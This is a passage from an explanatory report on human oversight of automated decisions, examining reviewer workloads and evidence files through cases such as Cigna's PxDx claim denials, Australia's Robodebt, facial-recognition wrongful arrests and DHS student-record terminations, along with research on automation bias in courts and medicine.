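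The customer needs to know about the hold and have a quick way to explain the payment, since a phone call could be enough to settle many false alarms. Sometimes a bank can't explain a hold without warning a criminal. Honest customers who get no explanation can't help clear up the mistake, which is a good reason to review their cases first.

### The staffing calculation

Suppose the agency in the fraud example screens its million people every month, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing its 10,890 flags then takes 10,890 × 20 ÷ 60 = 3,630 hours a month. If each reviewer has 110 hours a month left for reviews after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs 33 reviewers.

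With three reviewers, the agency has 330 hours of review time a month, or about 1 minute 49 seconds per case. If the reviewers spend 20 minutes on each case, they finish 990 and leave 9,900 waiting, and another 9,900 are added the following month. If the agency suspends payments as soon as the software flags someone, thousands of honest people will go without money because the agency assigned too few reviewers.

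The 20 minutes is an assumption, and the right figure varies widely. The EDPS notes that a reviewer needs much less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. An agency can estimate its own figure by timing experienced reviewers on a sample of real cases, with no time limit. It should do this before buying the system, because afterwards managers will be tempted to choose a figure that fits the staff they have.

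An agency with too few reviewers can raise the threshold, add staff or narrow the use of the system. The table shows the effect each would have. The figures for a higher threshold assume that the scores of fraudsters and honest people follow separate bell curves of the same width.

| | People screened | Flags a month | Reviewers needed | Fraudsters flagged | Fraudsters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
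| Add staff | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 33 | 900 | 100 |
| Raise the threshold | 1,000,000 | about 990 | 3 | about 600 | about 400 |
| Narrow the use to a random eleventh of people | about 91,000 | about 990 | 3 | about 82 | about 918 |

With the higher threshold, the agency misses about 300 more fraudsters a month, but it investigates only about 390 honest people instead of 9,990, and about 60% of its flags are correct. A system whose scores separate fraudsters from honest people less well would miss more fraudsters.

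If a reviewer costs £40,000 a year, the 30 extra people cost £1.2 million a year, or about £330 for each additional fraudster they help catch. That could easily be worth paying if the typical fraud runs to thousands of pounds, though the agency would still be opening files on nearly 10,000 honest people every month.

Narrowing the system's use looks like by far the worst option in the table because it leaves over 900,000 people unscreened. It does better when the agency can limit screening to a benefit where fraud is common, and it may be the only responsible choice if the system works badly for some groups. An agency could also limit what a flag leads to. If a flag only prompts a letter asking for a document, most honest people can clear themselves before a reviewer has to spend 20 minutes on their case.

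### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna shows what can happen when an organisation doesn't give its human reviewers enough time. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records of a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepted a given test or treatment. If they didn't match, the software sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for denial.

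The records covered two months of 2022, in which Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 20 minutes a claim, with each doctor reviewing for the same 110 hours a month, Cigna would have needed about 455 doctors. One former doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to sign off 50 claims, and former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records.

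Former executives said that before PxDx, Cigna often paid small bills without reviewing them because denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made it cheap to deny them instead. When the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

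Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate. In its fuller reply, Cigna said that PxDx applied to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checked were paid automatically, and that its denials made up less than 1% of all claims. According to Cigna, patients had already received their treatment, most paid nothing extra after a denial, and a doctor's office could resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. The company also said the process only matched codes, without algorithms or AI, and medical directors reviewed the claims that didn't match.

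Much of this fairly defends using software to sort small claims, and a patient whose doctor typed the wrong code probably needs a corrected form more than a second medical opinion. But the 94% are claims that nobody needed to review, so we still don't know how a doctor could review one of the others in 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the court has so far ruled only on whether their claims can proceed. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. He also found that three plaintiffs had no standing because PxDx hadn't handled their insurance claims. He let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue. The plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met that condition. The judge rejected a reading of the plan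 that would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026 the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties then asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October. At that point, the trial was scheduled for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

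### Signs of failure in the logs

An organisation can discover a problem like this without a leak, because most case-management software records when a reviewer opened a file and when she decided. The simplest check is the time between the two. Managers should look at the whole spread, not just the average, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds that took three seconds. They should also check whether the reviewer opened the file at all.

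Even without timings, a reviewer's workload can be used to estimate roughly how long each review took. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, according to ProPublica. If she spent 220 hours reviewing only these claims, she averaged about six and a half seconds on each.

Batch approval appears in the log as many decisions with the same timestamp, or a run of them a second apart. This can be innocent, since a reviewer may read 50 files over a morning and submit her decisions together. The log should then show that she opened the files at different times before submitting.

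Identical reasons across cases are harder to measure but perhaps more revealing. If hundreds of letters give the same reason, such as "not medically necessary", the reviewer may have added nothing to the system's output. Auditors can count how many explanations in a sample mention a fact about the individual that the system didn't supply. Simple cases will often share a reason, so a low count is a better warning sign where the cases differ widely.

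Managers should also follow these figures over time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research linking systems that gave direct answers to growing reliance, after which people missed even obvious errors. A team that took 15 minutes per case in January and takes four in June may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking. Managers can't tell which from the timings alone, so someone has to review some of the June cases again.

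### Robodebt and the missing inquiry

The Robodebt scheme removed most of the human work. Before Robodebt, the welfare department used the same comparison of tax records and declared income only to select about 20,000 files a year that had large discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't resolve the matter, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay information, and the department might raise a debt only after that.

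From 2015 the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times. Even at 20 minutes each, surely too little time to get an answer from an employer, reviewing them would have kept about 219 people busy for a year. The department instead expected to handle most cases online with little or no staff involvement. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

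If the recipient didn't explain the discrepancy, the software divided the income reported by the employer evenly across the fortnights in the period. For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the full year. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights and records her as earning $500 in each, including those when she had no work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. Although she owes nothing, the department could also add a 10% penalty to this amount.

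Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. The average was also a poor estimate of fortnightly earnings. Professor Peter Whiteford told ANU Reporter that experts had long known that many people on benefits don't have stable earnings through the year.

The recipient now had to disprove the figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income, but the software then averaged it and charged them. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts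 based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and said no new legislation was necessary. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

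Having a human in the loop is only part of the Commission's message, although a comment in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* sums it up that way. Staff handled the cases in a manual version in 2015, but it used the same employer data to raise a debt when the recipient didn't reply. An officer with only the averaged figure couldn't know that the student was unemployed for half the year. The old process worked better because officers investigated the recipient's circumstances.

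### When to call the decision automated

Some decisions don't need a person to review every case, and an organisation that can't review decisions properly should say that they are automated. The EDPS recommends presuming that a system is automated wherever its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The organisation then has to tell people what has happened and give them a real chance to object. The Robodebt Commission also wanted people to know when decisions about them were automated and how to challenge those decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

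Reviewing only appealed cases takes far fewer reviewers than reviewing every case. Suppose the agency in the fraud example acted on all its flags and waited for complaints, and 5% of the 9,990 honest people appealed. Two reviewers could handle those roughly 500 appeals, instead of 33, but the other 9,490 people would be left with a wrong decision. A 5% appeal rate is realistic for some kinds of case, since ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected that share of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

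Appealing can be hard even for an expert. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose health plan Cigna managed, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

Notice and appeal are therefore a reasonable substitute for prior review only when the flags are nearly always right and the organisation can easily reverse its actions. The person must also receive the notice, understand the reason, and have the evidence to answer it. A rejected claim with a mistyped diagnosis code could meet these conditions if the letter explained the mismatch and how to correct it. Robodebt notices met hardly any of them, because they often demanded thousands of dollars and didn't explain how the department had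 calculated the debt.

Admitting that a decision is automated doesn't satisfy a law or contract that requires a person to make it. In Arizona, an insurer can't deny a claim on medical grounds unless a medical director examines it. If the insurer can't afford that review for a $350 claim, it can still pay the claim without one.

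## The evidence and context a reviewer must be able to see

A reviewer whose screen shows only the output can do little more than confirm it, even with plenty of time. She needs a file that lets her compare the output with the records behind it and with the person's actual circumstances. The table lists what the file should contain and what each item helps her catch.

| In the file | What the reviewer can catch |
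|---|---|
| The source records behind the output | A figure that the software misread, miscopied or counted twice |
| The date and origin of each record | Information that is out of date, or that someone collected for another purpose |
| The details linking the records to this person | A record that belongs to someone else |
| How often the system is wrong in similar cases | A flag too weak to justify the proposed action |
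| Relevant facts that the system never received | An innocent explanation, or a danger that the score missed |
| The person's own account | A mistake that only they would notice, and evidence worth checking |
| The legal test for the proposed action | An output that answers a different question |

Reviewers should see original source records or full copies, because a summary from the same software will usually contain the same mistake. They should also see where each record came from, because similar-looking records can mean different things. For instance, a police record shows that officers arrested someone, but a reviewer may need the court record to learn how the case ended.

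A reviewer needs the error rate for cases like the one under review. Suppose 60% of a bank's fraud alerts are correct overall, but only 10% of those triggered by a customer using a new phone are. An analyst who knew only the 60% figure would greatly overestimate the chance that a new-phone alert was correct. The bank can calculate these rates from past reviews if analysts actually examined the alerts, but if they approved every alert without reading it, the records will show no errors.

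A reviewer who sees only the data the system used can catch a miscalculation, but not a missing fact. She is also unlikely to weigh the same numbers better than a statistical model, so she is most useful when she has information the system lacked. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a delivery firm where an algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. An employee reads the complaint itself, because a vague one may come from a customer who only wants to harass the driver. For a post flagged as a threat, the missing facts would include the rest of the conversation and how the two people know each other, though the writer's intent can still be hard to judge.

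### A fraud flag for the wrong Sarah Khan

Suppose Sarah Khan, who lives in Plymouth, has claimed unemployment benefit since January. In June the welfare agency's software flags her for undeclared earnings. The screen shows a match score of 94% and wages of £1,450 a month from a warehouse since February. A reviewer who saw only this would probably stop the benefit and ask for the money back.

This reviewer opens the payroll record and sees that it is for Sara Khan, born on 07/04/1988. The claimant is Sarah Khan, born on 04/07/1988. The software ignores a missing letter or a swapped day and month because clerks often make both mistakes. The employer had left out the worker's National Insurance number, which is unique to each person, so the software relied on the name and date of birth. The 94% measures how alike the two records are, not the probability that they belong to the same woman.

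Near matches like this are fairly common in large databases. If 400 other workers are called Sarah or Sara Khan, and their birthdays are spread evenly over 40 years, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them has the claimant's date of birth or its swapped version. An agency with 10,000 claimants whose names are equally common would link roughly 500 of them to a stranger.

Much of the other evidence leaves the question open. The payroll record has an address in Leeds, but the claimant could have moved without telling the agency. Her bank statements show no wages, but she could have a second account. When the reviewer phones her, she says she has never worked in Leeds, which a fraudster would also say. She also says she has been on a weekday training course in Plymouth, which is more useful because the reviewer can compare the attendance register with the warehouse's shifts.

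The reviewer settles the case by asking the warehouse for a copy of the form the worker filled in when it hired her. The form includes the missing National Insurance number, which belongs to a woman born on 7 April 1988 who has her own address and a work history going back years. The number therefore clearly belongs to another real person. A different number alone would have left some doubt, since a claimant hiding a job might give a false one.

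The reviewer clears the flag and the benefit continues. She also records that the two women are different people so that the software doesn't link them again the following month. Reading the form takes her only a few minutes, although the employer might take a week to find it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some evidence from real work suggests that reviewers with access to the underlying records can resist a wrong score. Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which combines predictions of whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The workers see the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory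 screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when a fault produced wrong scores. The software sometimes retrieved a zero where the county's records contained something else, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

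The workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those wrongly given that label. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an understated score and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores in that range later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

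They took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The workers could hear or read what the caller had reported and look up the family in the county's database, which still had the correct history. They had also learned to do the job without a score. The display did not explain the score or list the data behind it. The researchers thought that such a list might have exposed the fault but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

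The study doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who heard an alarming report would have sent an investigator whatever the score, and that alone could produce much of the pattern. The workers also followed most of the mandatory labels that were wrong, though this was probably partly because they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. Outside the highest scores, they were not much better at avoiding investigations when the score was too high, which is a serious problem for families under suspicion.

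These results don't apply to a reviewer who sees only the score, because without the call or the family's records she couldn't tell a correct 12 from a 12 that should have been a 19. De-Arteaga and colleagues also left open whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well as those who had learned the job without it.

### Arrests after a face match

A facial recognition search compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. It can return a list of candidates even if the suspect isn't in the database, and then every candidate is wrong.

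WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 after a facial recognition search rated him a 93% match for a man who had reportedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's. The score measures similarity, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for the chance that he was the culprit. The database had held tens of millions of photographs at its peak, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Even if only one stranger in a million looked that similar to the suspect, a search of 20 million people would find about 20 of them.

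Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Dillon is now suing with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He lived about 300 miles from the restaurant. His lawyers say that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, that licence-plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car in the area, and that he had told police about a scar running from his hairline to his nose. They also say that the officer left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the arrest warrant application. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has declined to comment. If the lawyers' account is right, the judge approved the warrant without seeing the most useful evidence.

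In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a series of bank thefts and reached different conclusions from the same facial recognition match to Angela Lipps, from Tennessee. West Fargo police declined to seek charges because the match was uncorroborated, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. A Fargo detective obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent over five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. She lived roughly 1,200 miles away and says she had never been to North Dakota (Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She also says that her financial and travel records would have placed her in Tennessee, and that she has a neck tattoo but the suspect did not. The city acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, but the police deny wrongdoing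 in response to her lawsuit, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

Police often try to confirm a match by showing a witness a set of photographs. In Dillon's case, a restaurant employee picked out his picture. Such an identification largely repeats the software's result, although it looks like separate evidence. The software selected Dillon because he resembled the man on the video, while police choose the other people in a lineup to fit a general description. A witness looking for the closest likeness may well pick the same face as the software, even if the culprit isn't in the lineup. The ACLU (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup".

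Suppose that 20% of face matches are correct and that witnesses pick out the real culprit 80% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance that police have the right person from 20% to 67%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike found by the software, and witnesses would pick him 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 25%. These rates are invented, but a lineup identification is always weaker evidence when the suspect is there because software matched his face.

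Showing a witness only the matched photograph is even worse. The witness has nobody else to choose and can guess that police already suspect this person. She may then remember the face from the photograph instead of the one at the scene, and a properly run lineup afterwards can't undo that.

Detroit now prohibits these practices. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay $300,000 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face match (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city did not admit liability, but a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

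The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) attaches the full agreement, under which Detroit police can't put someone in a photo lineup because of a face match alone. They also can't seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup identification, without further independent evidence such as DNA or phone data. The lineup must not include the photograph that the search produced, and only a witness who saw the suspect in person can take part. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time. Nobody may show the witness a picture of the suspect beforehand, or mention that police used facial recognition.

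The agreement also requires examiners to include in the file the original search image and any edited version, and to point out problems such as poor light or a partly hidden face. They must give the date of the matched photograph, and the number and dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database. This last detail is particularly useful because if the database has six pictures of a man and the search picked out only one, the resemblance may come from the lighting or the angle. The report goes with any warrant application so the judge can see it, and defence lawyers must be told that police used the technology (Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024)).

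Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest. Police can run searches only for serious violent crimes and the worst home invasions, so they can no longer run one in a shoplifting case like Williams's. The city also agreed to audit arrests that followed a match between 2017 and 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

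These requirements go much further than a printed warning. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning that a match was only a lead, according to the ACLU of Maryland. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knows of at least 16 such arrests in the United States. The real number is probably higher, because a suspect may never find out that police used the software.

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). Prosecutors had dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The ruling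 only lets his case continue. There is no federal law on facial recognition, so the file a judge sees depends heavily on local policy.

### The student records of 2025

Reviewers can also have the decisive fact in front of them and not use it. In spring 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, a law-enforcement database that includes missing people and people who were arrested but never convicted. Andre Watson, a DHS official, explained the operation under questioning (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025).

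The search produced over 16,000 hits. Watson estimated that 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, spent two to three weeks running the names. Even if the employees had worked on nothing else, they would have had only about three to nine minutes per hit. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* reports that they discarded hits where the student was not the person in the database, which left about 6,400 names. That suggests that around 60% of the hits were for the wrong person. A later check found 23 more false matches.

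DHS then sent the names to the State Department in batches. The State Department replied to one list of 735 students in less than 24 hours, and 15 minutes later a DHS official gave the instruction to terminate all their records in the student database. That is about 1.2 seconds per student, the same as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, although DHS staff had looked at the hits earlier.

Watson told the court that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. But Akshar Patel, one of the 735, had only a citation for reckless driving, and his record showed that the case had been dismissed. Mansi Bushireddy's student record was terminated over a shoplifting charge, although her database entry contained the word "DISMISSED", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*. Under the regulations, students lose their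 status over a criminal conviction only if it is for a violent crime with a possible sentence of more than a year. A reviewer who could see both that rule and the database entry could have cleared either student in under a minute.

The students had no chance to point this out. A lawyer for about 125 of them told the court that none had received notice. The government argued that a termination was only a "red flag" for universities to investigate, and that Patel was still in the country lawfully. Judge Ana Reyes replied that DHS could have written to the universities instead. A letter would have been a far more suitable response to a database hit, and it would have given each student a chance to explain.

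In May 2025, Judge Jeffrey White in California barred the government from cancelling students' legal status without an individual review (Bloomberg Law, *US Blocked From Revoking Visa Status of Foreign Students*, 2025). He modified the order that November after an appeal, but it still barred the government from arresting the students while the case continued and from undoing the restoration of the plaintiffs' records (Shuchart and Hefter, *W.B. v. Noem*, 2025).

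In 2026, the judge in Bushireddy's case went further, finding her termination arbitrary and refusing to treat the matter as closed even though the government had restored her record. A South Dakota court reached a similar result that year for a researcher with a dismissed drink-driving charge, because DHS couldn't identify any regulation that allowed the termination (Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026)). More time per student would therefore not have been enough if reviewers had still checked only whether the right person was in the database.

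### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Vendors may refuse to reveal how their systems work, but a reviewer seldom needs the source code. She needs the data used in this case, where it came from, how often similar outputs are wrong and what the system handles badly. The organisation already has much of this information or can find it out by testing, and the purchase contract should require the vendor to supply the rest. Allegheny's workers departed from wrong scores without any explanation of how the software had produced them. If a vendor won't provide the information a reviewer needs, the organisation should treat the output as a tip and look for separate evidence before acting on it.

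Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because a fuller file lets more people read about someone's health, family or debts. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that reviewers must still limit the data they use, and that people may dislike being asked for more. It also warns that reviewers have prejudices, which is another reason to leave out irrelevant details.

An agency can give reviewers access in stages. The reviewer of Sarah Khan's case needs the payroll record immediately, needs the other woman's hiring form only once the identity is in doubt, and never needs either woman's medical history. The agency should also record who opens each document and why. Detroit logs the officer's name, date, case number and reason for each facial recognition search, and keeps the log for at least a year.

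Security concerns usually justify withholding information from a suspect, but not from the reviewer. A bank analyst needs to know which pattern triggered an alert, even when the bank can't tell the customer. If a flag is based on secret intelligence, the agency should choose a reviewer who is cleared to read it, because someone who sees only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

Sometimes the secrecy has no such justification. A deputy director at the ACLU, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, said police in some cases deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. A judge who doesn't know that a suspect's name came from a face search has no reason to ask how clear the photograph was.

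## How seeing a score changes a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer with a complete file still has to decide how much weight to give the score. She may follow an output that is wrong or override one that is right. She may also override more often for one group of people than for another, perhaps without noticing. Researchers have found evidence of all three failures but disagree about how common each is. People in experiments usually adjust their judgements somewhat towards a score, while judges in real courts often depart from it.

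### Predictions with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online and showed each of them short profiles of 25 real American defendants. Courts had released all these defendants before trial, so the researchers knew which ones had later missed court or been arrested again. Participants estimated each defendant's chance of either outcome, in steps of 10%, and earned more for accurate estimates. Of the participants, 304 also saw a prediction from a statistical model that was about as accurate as the tools American courts use.

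Seeing the model's prediction made participants more accurate. Those who saw it averaged 0.786 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.756 for those who didn't. The model alone scored 0.807, so seeing its prediction closed only about 59% of the gap. Participants who saw the prediction wrongly predicted trouble for 14.8% of the defendants who caused none, compared with 17.7% for participants who didn't see it and 10.1% for the model alone. Only 23.7% of the participants who saw the prediction beat the model over their 25 cases.

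The outcomes were hard for both people and the model to predict. Green and Chen drew their defendants from data in which 29.8% of defendants missed court or were arrested again. If the rate was similar among the 500 they used, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.791, slightly better than the people who saw the model's predictions.

Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy had no relation to how well it did on their 25 cases. This isn't very surprising, since 25 cases is a small sample for judging a moderately accurate model. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. The ten who said they had simply followed the model did better on average than those who tried to combine it with their own judgement.

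The profiles contained the same five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost nothing useful to add. The result therefore doesn't show that people always make a model's predictions worse.

Green and Chen measured the model's influence by comparing the average estimates of people who saw its prediction with those of people who didn't. On average, seeing the prediction moved people 61% of the way towards it. If people without the model put a man's risk at 40% and the model predicted 60%, those who saw the prediction would say about 52%.

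Another experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), found a much weaker effect. Its participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 research review in *Man and Machine*. People who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

### Doctors reading scans

Doctors can often establish the right diagnosis eventually, so medical studies show more directly when someone has followed a wrong output. Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without AI help. This let the researchers look for diagnoses that a clinician got right without the AI but wrong with it. According to Bauer, they attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias.

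That figure is a share of the errors, not of all the diagnoses, and it doesn't show that the AI did more harm than good. Suppose clinicians made 200 errors in 1,000 diagnoses on their own and 110 with the AI, including 50 they made because they followed it. Automation bias would then account for 45.5% of the errors, but the AI would have prevented 140 errors and caused 50.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses "error of commission" for accepting a wrong output and "error of omission" for missing something the system didn't flag. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again.

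*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) found that inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists were all prone to automation bias when reading breast scans with suggestions from an AI system.

Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. Contextual information that the AI lacked did improve their performance.

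These results are compatible, because the same radiologist can accept a wrong output on one scan and reject a correct one on the next. If these mistakes roughly cancel out the benefit of the correct outputs she accepts, her average performance will hardly change. An organisation that measures only the average could conclude that the AI has no influence on her, although it has changed many of her decisions.

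### Two scores for the same applicant

Few studies have randomly varied the scores that experts see while making real decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did so at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

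The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications. No applicant received a score from a model the researchers knew to be worse, so the experiment avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving applicants bad scores.

The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. Showing the higher score made these applicants 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

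The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The results are consistent with the higher score raising that rate by up to about one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions among applicants who happened to get it. The experiment rules out officers mechanically following the score, but not a modest influence.

The officers always saw a score, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have largely ignored the scores, or may have used them but not cared about a difference of a point or two. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

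### Judges and risk scores

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. According to an evaluation summarised by Green and Chen, the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Judges must therefore have rejected the recommendation for at least 55% of all defendants.

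Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that in Virginia felony cases, higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences and lower scores led them to give shorter ones. They also found that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Judges used the scores less over time, and the tool didn't bring the gains in public safety that its designers expected, as Lee and colleagues recount.

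A judge who overrides a risk score to give a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may still understand the risk. Young people reoffend more often, but the judge may also think they deserve less blame. Sentencing involves more than prediction, so a researcher can't tell from the override alone whether the judge misread the risk or gave more weight to something else.

The strongest test of a score's influence in court is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that produces two scores and a violence flag. Imai and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether judges received the assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who received it followed its recommendations 70% of the time. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges' rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

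Judges and the tool both respond to a defendant's criminal record and would often agree anyway, so the 70% doesn't measure the tool's influence. The comparison with the control group is much more informative, but the trial could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points, assuming the two groups were about the same size and about 30% of defendants had the outcome in question.

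A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them. The tool made more mistakes about reoffending than the judges did, and it recommended cash bail unnecessarily often. In that court, a judge who always followed the tool would probably have done worse than one who never saw it, whereas the people in Green and Chen's experiment would have done better by following their model every time.

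Whether an override helps also depends on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges. Courts had assigned cases at random, so the judges received broadly similar defendants and could be compared more fairly. The judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court.

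More information about a case therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell which facts matter. This finding is only suggestive because it comes from 62 judges, but it is consistent with what happened among the Allegheny hotline workers, who had useful information about each family and knew how to interpret it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too heavily. Their review is mostly about the United States and isn't exhaustive. It covers a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. Risk tools were associated with fewer people in custody and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

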